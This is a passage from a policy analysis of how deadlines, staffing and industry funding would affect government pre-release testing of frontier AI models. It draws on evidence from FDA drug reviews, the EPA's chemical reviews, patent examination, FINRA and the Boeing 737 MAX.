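|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 64% | 27 days | 31% | 37% |
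| 5 | 66% | 31% | 5.5 days | 6% | 18% |
| 6 | 55% | 14% | 1.6 days | 1% | 15% |

A sixth team makes much less difference than the fifth. In this example, about 14 per cent of reviews would take more than 60 days even with no queue. More staff would speed up those reviews only if several teams could work on the same model.

Waiting times rise steeply as the teams approach full capacity. If 45 models arrived each year instead of 40, four teams would still have enough time to review them all, but the average wait would rise from 27 days to about 83. With 40 models and an average review of 24 days instead of 30, the average wait would fall to about 6 days, almost as short as if the agency hired a fifth team. An agency whose teams were idle for a third of the year might therefore have about the right number of staff, even if a budget committee thought it had too many.

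The formula assumes that review times vary a great deal. If real reviews were more alike, waits would be shorter, and if every review took exactly 30 days, the average wait would be roughly half as long. The formula also assumes that one company's launch has no effect on another's, so waits would be longer if releases were bunched together. Finally, the example treats the teams as interchangeable, but CAISI divides its teams by subject, so a backlog at one could hold up the whole review.

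A 60-day limit would not change the number of teams or the work each model needs. With four teams, about 15 of the 40 models a year would reach day 60 with their tests unfinished. Under OpenAI's blueprint or the American AI Security Act, the developer could then release the model. If the testers kept working on it after release, the models behind it would wait as long as before. If they stopped, the queue would get shorter, but that model's tests would never be finished.

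## What have deadlines done to the quality of review in other fields?

Deadlines clearly change when reviewers decide, but it is less certain that they make the decisions worse. The evidence that they do is strongest for US patents, where examiners who have less time for each application grant more of them. For drugs, several studies have linked approvals made just before a deadline to later safety problems, but economists at the FDA dispute the link.

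A missed deadline can also do harm if the law then lets the product through without a decision. US law once allowed this for new drugs and new industrial chemicals. Congress ended the practice for drugs in 1962 and for chemicals in 2016. Both times it also changed what the reviewer had to find, so comparing the years before and after does not isolate the effect of ending the practice.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

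In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent, and no law required a safety test. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. An application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the FDA acted, so inaction amounted to approval. The FDA could postpone that date to as late as the 180th day, and it could refuse an application after offering the company a hearing.

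In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The agency gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the month before. She and her colleagues found that many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies, and that Merrell had little data on how the body absorbed the drug or on the effects of long-term use. In November, before the 60-day review deadline, Kelsey told the company that its application was incomplete.

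An incomplete application could not take effect. When Merrell sent more material, a new 60-day period began, and Kelsey again found gaps. In February 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage while taking thalidomide, and she asked Merrell about it. By May she also wanted evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell repeatedly pressed her for a decision and complained to her superiors. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

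Kelsey first stopped the review deadline from running because evidence was missing, before she knew about the birth defects. Missing evidence is also a ground for putting a clinical trial on hold today. But under the 1938 law, she had to find a new reason every two months while the company pressed for an answer. With a less stubborn reviewer or a better-prepared application, thalidomide could have been on sale in the United States before the end of 1960.

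The 60-day rule also did not cover drugs that companies gave out for research. Merrell sent thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave them to patients, including pregnant women. The patients often did not know that the drug was experimental, and some of the women had babies with the same defects. A law that required AI testing only before general release would similarly fail to cover limited previews and use inside the developer's company.

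In July 1962, newspapers reported Kelsey's part in the affair. The coverage revived a stalled drug bill, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October. A new drug now needed the FDA's explicit approval, and its maker had to prove it was effective as well as safe. Congress still gave the FDA 180 days, but a drug whose review ran over stayed off the market. By 1991 the average review had lengthened to 33 months, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

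The new lapse rule can explain only part of that growth. Proving that a drug works requires larger trials, which give reviewers more to read, and the FDA's staff did not always keep pace with the work. But the change did mean that a slow review, which before 1962 could harm people who took an unsafe drug, instead harmed companies and patients waiting for a useful one.

Thalidomide is a single case, and the 60-day rule did not put the drug on general sale. The case is better evidence of how much such a rule depends on the reviewer's power to reject an incomplete application, and OpenAI's blueprint would not give CAISI a similar power. If users could reach a model only through its developer's servers, the developer could switch it off as soon as someone discovered a danger. That would prevent further harm, as the German withdrawal did, but would come too late for anyone already hurt. If the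 developer had published the model's weights, it could not prevent further harm.

### Drug approvals just before the target date

By the late 1980s drug companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, were complaining that the FDA was too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews. In return the FDA agreed to act on 90 per cent of applications by a target date. For priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, the target was six months after submission. For standard drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997.

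The FDA's deadlines were target dates, so a drug stayed off the market if its review ran late. The FDA could meet a target by sending the application back to the company with a list of problems. But a late decision did not count towards the year's goal, and the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many targets. By 2008, fees paid for about half of its new-drug reviews.

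*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined how the targets changed when the FDA approved drugs. It used 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, and estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if it had not already done so, expressed as a multiple of a baseline rate (a hazard ratio). For priority drugs under the six-month target, the ratio was 2.1 in the fourth month, 17.5 in the sixth and 1.5 in the eighth. No such peak appeared before 1992.

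The results for standard drugs are more persuasive, because the target moved and the peak moved with it.

| Month of review | Hazard ratio with a 12-month target | Hazard ratio with a 10-month target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Both columns also have a smaller peak three months after the target, in month 15 and month 13, and priority drugs have one in month nine. This is probably because the FDA could extend a target by three months if the company submitted major new material late in the review, which would have created a second deadline with its own rush. The estimates for single months are imprecise, though, and the fall after month 10 under the shorter target is not statistically significant.

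Researchers agree much less about whether the rush made drugs less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before their targets with drugs approved at other times. They reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second later left the market for safety reasons or gained a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind of label warning.

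FDA staff could not reproduce these numbers and sent the journal a detailed objection. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the corrected rates were 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near the target and 5 per cent of 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. With so few cases, four or five missing warnings were enough to cut the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three. At the 5 per cent rate, about four of the drugs approved near their targets would have had problems, instead of 13.

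Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the target date, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In the corrected data, only 88 of 314 drugs (28 per cent) fall into that group. The FDA and the researchers may have been counting from different dates. An application that the FDA has sent back gets a new target date when the company resubmits it, while the 2012 study describes a clock that runs from the first submission. The FDA would then count a drug approved on the last day of its second review as on deadline, but the researchers would not.

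The 2012 study repeated the safety analysis on 337 drugs. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before the target with all the others, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status, the year and the company's experience. For the drugs approved near the target, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. These drugs also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. All three results are in the same direction, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The reported standard errors imply 95 per cent ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

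Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the FDA was skimping on the last stage of its reviews, when it consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they had to rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Among drugs with deadlines, those approved just before the deadline also seemed less likely to have had a committee review, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models.

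In *Time Enough for Safety*, three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reject the 2012 result. They argue that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables and that the data contained several clear errors. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". They worked for the agency under criticism, but they also knew its records well, and Carpenter's team had already had to correct its own data once. The loss of significance does not prove that there was no effect, since a sample with a few dozen safety problems can easily be too small to detect a real effect.

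A later study supported Carpenter's position. Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, of which 23.6 per cent were approved near the deadline, according to Healio (2017). Their paper, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), reports that the near-deadline drugs had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. Many of the same drugs must appear in the earlier studies, so this evidence is only partly independent.

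Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events of other drugs, so short reviews cannot be the whole problem. The FDA probably finishes quickly when the evidence is clear and takes until the target date on harder cases. If so, some of the extra safety problems among last-minute approvals come from the drugs themselves and would have appeared even with longer reviews. The 2012 study controlled for novelty and priority, which reduces this concern but does not remove it, because a drug can be hard to judge for other reasons.

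The clustering of approvals around targets is well established. The link with safety problems has appeared in more than one dataset, but its size is uncertain, the FDA's economists dispute it, and nobody has shown that the deadline caused it. Because all these studies cover only drugs that the FDA approved, they also cannot show whether reviewers short of time sent back good drugs.

The fees introduced in 1992 paid for more reviewers, and employment at the FDA's drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so it is hard to credit deadlines alone for faster reviews, which averaged 19 months by 2001. But the safety comparisons are between drugs reviewed under the same fee system, so the general growth in staff cannot easily explain the differences in safety. A temporary staff shortage still could, because an overworked division might both finish late and make more mistakes, and the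 2012 safety models have no variable for staffing.

Reviewers may also hurry without any official deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6 per cent of approvals, more than double the average for other months, with smaller surges at month-ends and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death. The effect was larger in years when a regulator had approved few drugs before December, which suggests that officials were hurrying to finish pending applications before the year ended.

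Cohen and colleagues found no sign that drugs approved in December were more complex, or that companies had timed their applications to get December approvals. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, they estimate that rushed review causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They also acknowledge that they cannot observe the benefits to patients who got a drug sooner, which could outweigh the harm if regulators are generally too cautious.

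The FDA's reply to this study includes an argument for formal deadlines. A spokesperson said that almost 40 per cent of its approvals came in December during the 1980s and up to 1992, and that approvals have been more spread out since, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*. That would make sense, because each application now has its own target date, whereas the end of the year is the same for all of them. An AI reviewer with no statutory deadline might likewise hurry to finish before a launch date, a congressional hearing or the end of its budget year.

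The pressure on an AI reviewer would depend on who is harmed when it misses a deadline. The FDA risked losing fees, so it had a reason to decide on time. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would lose nothing directly by being late. It might therefore have less reason to rush its review than the NSA, which could lose its chance to require safeguards if it were late under the American AI Security Act.

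A hosted AI model is usually easier to repair than a drug. The developer can change the safeguards for every user at once, while a new drug label helps only if doctors read it. Problems may also appear sooner. Among drugs in Downing's study that had a safety event, the median time to the first one was 4.2 years, whereas users start looking for jailbreaks on the day a model is released. A mistake in a rushed review of a hosted model might therefore last for days instead of years. A model with open weights is harder to repair than a drug, because a regulator can at least order a drug off the shelves.

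### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the period to 180 days. If the EPA took no action before the period ended, the company could start production.

The company did not have to test the chemical before notifying the EPA, so reviewers often had to predict its dangers from its structure and from what they knew about similar substances. To restrict the chemical, they had to find grounds before the deadline, so a lack of data and a lack of time both favoured the manufacturer. About nine in ten new chemicals completed the process without restriction. Some were surely harmless, and the figure alone does not show how many the EPA would have restricted with more time or better data.

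The old 90-day deadline was more flexible in practice than on paper. When the EPA was worried about a chemical, the company would often agree to suspend the review period while they negotiated conditions, because the EPA might otherwise issue a formal order against it. A company that waited out the 90 days could start production, but it risked a dispute with the agency that would also review its next chemical.

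Congress reversed the lapse rule in 2016 and left the length of the review unchanged. The EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, production can begin. If it finds a possible risk, or lacks the information to judge, it must issue an order that limits or forbids production until the company has dealt with the problem. If the EPA misses the deadline, it generally has to refund the company's fee, but it must still make the finding before production can begin.

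The EPA has mostly been late since then. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA typically met the deadline for less than 10 per cent of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. The American Chemistry Council's *New Chemicals Analysis* gives an undated count of 409 out of 446 pending chemicals past the 90-day mark. The council lobbies for manufacturers, and a count of pending cases exaggerates how common delays are, because slow cases stay in it longer. If the EPA received ten notices a month and finished half of them in one month and half in 11, the slow reviews would be half of the total but 55 of the 60 pending at any time. GAO's figure avoids most of this bias because it covers completed reviews, and it shows that delays are just as common.

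The EPA, GAO and manufacturers agree that the delays are real but disagree about their cause. EPA officials told GAO that having to make a finding on every chemical greatly increased their work, and the EPA has also blamed a shortage of staff and money. GAO found in its earlier report that the EPA had struggled to recruit and train the people it needed. In 2025 GAO put more weight on management and faulted the EPA for having no standardised review process. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) points out that this was closer to the manufacturers' view.

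The new lapse rule probably contributed too, though it is hard to say how much. Before 2016, a file in effect closed if the EPA reviewer did nothing for 90 days, whereas now it stays open and adds to the queue. The old system could therefore keep to its timetable even when the EPA had too few staff. The shortage led to visible delays only once Congress required an answer for every chemical.

A higher share of restricted chemicals after 2016 also would not prove that dangerous ones had got through because of the old deadline. The EPA must now issue an order whenever it lacks enough information, so a chemical with the same data could have gone unrestricted in 2015 and come under an order in 2017. That difference would come from the change in the burden of proof, even if reviewers had spent the same time on each review.

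The chemicals case is the best warning for AI about a law that requires a positive finding without providing the staff to make it. Delay could cost more for AI than for chemicals, because a chemical may still be worth selling after six months, while a frontier model may already have a successor. Delay can also reduce safety. People keep using a more toxic chemical while a safer replacement is under review, and they would likewise keep using an older AI model while waiting for a successor with better safeguards.

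The argument for requiring a finding before release is stronger where nobody can undo the release. Some chemicals persist in soil and water for decades after production stops, and open-weight models similarly cannot be recalled. The public depends less on a finding before release when a model is hosted, provided that somebody keeps testing it afterwards and can have it switched off.

### Patent examiners with less time per application

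The US patent office gives its examiners a budget of hours for each application instead of a single deadline. They spend an average of 19 hours reading the application, searching for earlier inventions and deciding whether the new one deserves a patent. Each promotion through the civil service grades cuts the budget by 10 to 15 per cent, and examiners at the top are expected to finish in about half the time allowed at the bottom.

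*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) measures the effect of the cuts in review time that come with promotion. It compares each examiner's decisions before and after a series of promotions, which removes differences between strict and lenient examiners. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that the examiners had not simply become better at recognising good inventions.

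IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that, in a study of 1.4 million patent applications, examiners at grade 14 had a grant rate 29 per cent higher than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examination time would lower the patent office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, but the office has not tried this.

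The main rival explanation is experience. Earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that more experienced examiners grant more patents, as a discussant of the study pointed out in Written Description (2014). But experience grows gradually, while the time budget drops on the day of a promotion, so a sudden change then more likely comes from the lost hours. Promotion can also bring other changes on the same day, such as less supervision, which are harder to rule out.

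The patent office also has a financial reason to grant patents. Wasserman testified to the Senate that examination fees cover less than half the cost of examining, and that the office makes up the difference with fees it collects only on granted patents. Applicants can also file repeatedly for the same invention, so a grant ends the examiner's work but a refusal may not. Frakes and Wasserman treat these as separate problems and propose a separate remedy for each. Neither problem explains very well why the same examiner would grant patents more readily after a promotion, because both existed beforehand.

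There is no lapse rule here either, so an application that the office has not reached stays pending. But the law presumes that an application meets the requirements. An examiner who has found no reason to refuse it by the end of the allotted hours is supposed to allow the patent, even if another day's search would have produced a reason. Frakes and Wasserman argue that a lack of time therefore leads examiners to grant patents.

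Testing an AI model has the same weakness as patent examination if testers must prove that the model is dangerous. The test results look the same whether a jailbreak does not exist or the testers did not have time to find it. With fewer hours, testers would find fewer flaws and pass more models, even if they finished every review before the deadline and the lapse rule never applied. This finding probably applies to AI testing better than the other findings on deadlines do, because patent examiners and red-teamers both search for something that may not be there.

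Patents and AI models differ more in the consequences of a mistake. Most patents never earn much or reach a court, so it can make sense to examine them all lightly and look closely only at the few that people fight over. A court can cancel a bad patent later, and the harm until then is mainly financial. Developers release only a few frontier models a year, each with very many users, and a flaw in one could contribute to deaths. Switching off a hosted model limits the damage much as cancelling a patent does, but no court or regulator can withdraw model weights once they are published.

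Promotion reduces the hours a patent examiner has for each application, whereas a statutory deadline limits calendar days. A reviewer can partly make up for fewer days by adding testers. Eight testers working for 30 days supply as many working days as four working for 60, although some steps must be done in sequence, such as retesting after the developer has fixed a flaw. A 30-day limit would reduce the quality of a review much as the promotions did if the number of testers stayed the same, but much less if the reviewer could assign more testers to each model.

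## Can a body paid for by AI companies test them rigorously?

More testers would help a reviewer meet a short deadline. Industry money could pay for skills and computing power that Congress has not funded so far, but it could also give the companies influence over the people who test their models. FINRA has long depended on its members' fees, and its record is mixed. Brokers with a history of misconduct often stay in business, though no study cited here shows that a publicly funded regulator would have kept them out.

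### Why supporters want the companies to pay

On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argues that industry funding would let FARO, the regulator Google has proposed, hire computer scientists at market salaries. FARO could also revise its standards as models change every few months, whereas a standard written into law can stay fixed for years. He would keep the government's classified tests alongside FARO's.

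Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public-affairs firm, writes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that members' fees could pay for evaluators and testing equipment without a yearly vote in Congress. CAISI's flat budget of $10 million makes this a serious argument. More money can also shorten testing, because a search for jailbreaks finishes sooner on more processors.

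Thomas expects the companies to want real enforcement, at least against each other, because a given rule burdens some developers more than others, so some member will usually gain when the body enforces it. That seems plausible when only one company finds a rule hard to meet, but less so when a test would delay every member's next model. Thomas also wants only the body's board to be able to remove board members, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

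### Why critics expect capture

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI tester to the credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent capture by having more public governors than industry ones on its board. Nguyen and colleagues report a worry that "composition drift" can weaken this protection, as the public governors' conflicts of interest change and the board focuses less on the public's priorities.

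Money is only one source of influence. Gondwe (2026) points out in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that the companies would also supply much of FARO's knowledge and sit on its board. He is particularly concerned that Google wants FARO to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator with that duty would find it harder to hold back a model on the grounds of incomplete evidence, even if every board member was independent.

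Capture can also make a regulator too strict. The largest developers could support tests that new competitors cannot afford. Hoefer supports a FINRA-style body but warns in the Washington Examiner that it could become a cartel for the largest labs, because it might begin with a handful of members, while FINRA has more than 3,200. Thomas shares the concern because the membership threshold determines both who bears the costs and who votes on the rules. Both would keep the members from setting that threshold.

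Critics say FINRA is too gentle with its biggest members. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, who said that fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. Critics also complain that FINRA labelled no firms as "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so for high-risk firms, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG's count calls for some caution because the firm makes its money advising litigators in disputes with brokers.

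### Repeat misconduct among brokers

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) provide better evidence in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*. They collected the records of about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA at some time between 2005 and 2015. FINRA sorts the entries on these records into 23 categories. The researchers counted six as misconduct, including criminal convictions, final regulatory penalties and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award.

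About 7 per cent of advisers had at least one such entry. Among current advisers with a record, 27 per cent had two or more entries, though the paper's abstract gives the share of repeat offenders as roughly a third. If misconduct occurred at random, that share would be about 2 per cent. An average of 0.6 per cent of advisers had a new entry each year. Advisers with an earlier offence had a rate 2.4 percentage points higher than colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, which made them about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

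Employers punished misconduct more than these numbers suggest. Almost half the offenders had left their firm by the following year. But 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm with more past offenders on its staff. Some firms seem to specialise in customers who do not check advisers' records, even though FINRA publishes them.

It is hard to say how much of this is FINRA's fault. Egan and colleagues found the same patterns among investment advisers registered with the SEC, a government agency, but about 84 per cent of those advisers were also registered with FINRA, so the comparison is only weak evidence against blaming industry funding. The study also cannot show how many brokers would have offended without FINRA. It does show that neither FINRA nor the market reliably removes people who are known to be risky.

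The study is most relevant to AI proposals that depend on publicity, such as OpenAI's blueprint. Public records did not drive out dishonest brokers, partly because many customers never looked at them. A warning about one of five famous AI companies would get far more attention. Large business customers would probably read it, but someone using a free chatbot might not.

### How brokers get complaints removed

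A broker can ask an arbitrator to delete a complaint from the public record. This process, called expungement, does not apply to criminal, civil or regulatory entries. Brokers' advocates defend it because FINRA publishes many allegations that nobody has verified.

*Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob 2021) found 6,660 requests to expunge allegations between 2007 and 2016, equal to about 12 per cent of the allegations that customers and firms had made. Arbitrators granted 84 per cent of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers with an earlier expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to face new allegations, which suggests that arbitrators were not deleting only false complaints.

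Those brokers might have been riskier anyway, so Honigsberg and Jacob used a source of chance in the process. FINRA draws up a random list of possible arbitrators for each case, and some lists happen to contain more lenient arbitrators. From this variation, they estimated that a broker who won expungement in a borderline case went on to have 0.31 more years with allegations than one who lost. Much of the difference came from further allegations that the broker later had deleted too. Honigsberg and Jacob suggest that winning expungement may encourage brokers to take more risks, and that it spares them the heavier penalties FINRA gives to repeat offenders.

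The hearings are often one-sided. Edwards (2023) describes a study by an association of investors' lawyers, which found that arbitrators granted 90 per cent of requests and investors took part in only 10 per cent. He notes that investors gain nothing by attending and can expect the broker's side to call their complaints false. Some brokers avoid the customer by bringing a case against their own firm. InvestmentNews' *Securities lawyers call on Finra to halt expungement process* reports that such cases rose from 59 in 2015 to 545 in 2018, while the share granted fell from 93 to 81 per cent. The lawyers behind these studies represent investors, but the grant rates they report are close to the one Honigsberg and Jacob found.

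An AI body could have the same problem even if none of its officials were corrupt. A developer disputing a failed test would send lawyers and engineers to the hearing, but the people the model might harm would not be represented. Someone would need the job of defending the test result, because the body could not rely on the public to do it.

### What the SEC's supervision has missed

The SEC is supposed to catch FINRA's failures, and GAO must evaluate the SEC's oversight every three years. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2012) found that the SEC regularly inspected FINRA's examination and enforcement work but gave little or no attention to its governance or executive pay. SEC officials blamed competing priorities and a lack of resources. Neither the SEC nor FINRA reviewed FINRA's existing rules to see whether they worked, though FINRA began doing so in 2014.

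By 2021 the SEC was examining more of FINRA. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2021) covered 69 SEC reviews of FINRA over three years. The reviews often found deficiencies, which FINRA then proposed to fix. However, the SEC had no documented procedure for deciding which deficiencies to follow up, and it measured its own performance by tasks such as holding meetings. The SEC corrected both problems in June 2022. One new measure was the share of the most serious deficiencies that FINRA had fixed within 24 months. An AI supervisor would need a much shorter limit than that, because OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra in about five months.

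GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024) reported further progress. The SEC met two of its three new goals but could not assess the third, on how quickly FINRA corrects serious deficiencies, because it found none that year. The report does not show whether FINRA had improved or the inspections had missed something, because GAO left out the SEC's findings, which the SEC treats as sensitive. Financial Planning's *SEC blocks details of FINRA exams, again* says these GAO reviews may be the only regular, independent look at how the SEC supervises FINRA. SEC officials told GAO that limited resources still affect how many reviews they conduct.

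These reviews show that a public supervisor can take decades to organise its oversight of a private regulator, though they do not show that the industry has captured FINRA. They also show that outsiders may still be unable to judge the result of that oversight. Secrecy would be harder to avoid in AI, where some findings could help an attacker.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Public funding does not prevent capture either. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that Amodei wants to copy for AI, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Under a long-standing system of delegation, it relied on Boeing employees to do part of the safety work. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both accidents.

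The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The system did not ensure that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were independent enough, and FAA engineers struggled to both certify aircraft and oversee those employees. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) noted that the FAA was still short of engineers.

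In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "regulatory capture" for the FAA's weak oversight. AirInsight quotes the committee's finding that, in several cases, Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf failed to pass on important safety information. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. An AI testing body would have the same problems, even with excellent testers, if it relied on developers for information or let its managers ignore the testers' conclusions.

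A whistleblower report from the Senate Commerce Committee describes a sharper conflict, in which Kucera had to test engines for the FAA while his job also required him to prepare them to pass. The SRO proposals would avoid this arrangement because the testers would work for the SRO, not for a developer. Thomas would second company staff only to the committees that draft rules.

The 737 MAX was also the 12th variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models, and the OIG still lists its recommendation to update the rule as open. AI developers also improve their models in steps. A change that looked minor could fall below the thresholds for a new evaluation in OpenAI's blueprint, much as MCAS escaped close scrutiny by the FAA.

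### Which safeguards would help

**Independent governors.** A majority of independent governors would stop the companies from outvoting everyone else. FINRA has one more public governor than industry governors by its own list, or two more by Thomas's count. Thomas wants a margin of two or three for AI. But he would also require most of the industry governors to approve each independent candidate, so that the companies respect the person chosen. This would let the industry block anyone known for being tough, and over time it could produce the drift that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

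Gondwe would also limit how freely officials can move between the regulator and the companies. That matters as much for the staff as for the board. A tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to test its models less strictly now, and the board might never learn which tests they skipped.

**Elected industry seats.** FINRA's members elect some of its industry governors, and Thomas would have AI developers elect theirs instead of giving each company a seat. Elections make it harder for one company to push through a rule that hurts its rivals, but they don't address interests that all the developers share, such as cheaper tests. With only five members, elections could even make matters worse, because three companies voting together could win every seat decided by a simple majority. Thomas accepts that each founding company may need its own seat at first, with elections starting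 once the membership has grown.

**A levy on computing.** Companies that fund a regulator can threaten to pay less. Thomas therefore proposes a levy on providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a percentage of spending on computing. If that spending were $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $200 million, 20 times CAISI's budget. No single developer could cut off the money. However, Google both builds frontier models and rents out computing power, so at least one developer would still be among the largest payers.

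The levy would also leave the companies in control of access to their models. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that cover both money and access, including access to models a company uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. They would also pay for the work of defining "safe" entirely with money from outside the industry, and spend the companies' money on shared testing tools. This split would protect the standards better than a levy would. But if the outside money came from Congress, the standards would again depend on the yearly appropriations that industry funding was meant to avoid.

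**Random assignment of evaluators.** If developers choose their own evaluators, an evaluator can win business by being lenient. The FRONTIER Act carries this risk because the largest developers would hire their own verifiers. Assigning evaluators at random would remove the choice, but letting developers reject some of them could easily weaken this protection, as FINRA's arbitration rules show. In a typical case with one arbitrator, FINRA draws ten names at random, then lets each side strike up to four and rank the rest. If the only parties are a broker and a friendly employer, both may prefer a lenient arbitrator and use their strikes to remove stricter ones. An AI body should let developers reject an evaluator only for a proven conflict of interest.

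Random assignment also cannot help if every available evaluator is lenient, or if only two have the necessary expertise and security clearance. The Cato Institute suggests having evaluators audit one another and publishing measures of their performance. For example, a second team could repeat a sample of tests on the same model, and a large gap in the results would identify a team that was missing problems.

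A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them safely without making it safer in general. Keeping the tests secret makes this harder. But if the testers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to record the questions, so the body would need a secure copy of the model or frequent new tests. Secrecy will not help if the tests are too easy, and it makes a biased test harder for the public to notice.

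As a partial answer, Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing ratings, giving the developer the detailed findings in confidence and classifying only the most dangerous capabilities. The developer would then know what to fix without seeing every test question, and outsiders could at least compare the ratings with how the model behaved after release.

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) might write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. Thomas would let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. The supervisor could also punish developers directly and penalise the SRO for failing to enforce its rules. These powers are the only safeguard that still works when the whole board has become too lenient.

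This arrangement works only if the SRO believes the supervisor would notice a careless evaluation and replace it. Supporters want an SRO because the government cannot hire enough skilled testers, yet the supervisor would need some of its own, though fewer than the SRO because it could check a sample of the work. If Congress built the supervisor from CAISI, as Thomas proposes, and left its budget at $10 million a year, the SRO would have little reason to fear it. The FAA had the legal authority to question Boeing's work on MCAS but still did not understand the system in time.

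In the Washington Examiner, Hoefer proposes that a compulsory system end after five years unless Congress renews it. This could help remove a captured regulator that nobody had managed to reform, but it would also give developers a fixed date by which to lobby for weaker rules.

### How a small budget can defeat a deadline

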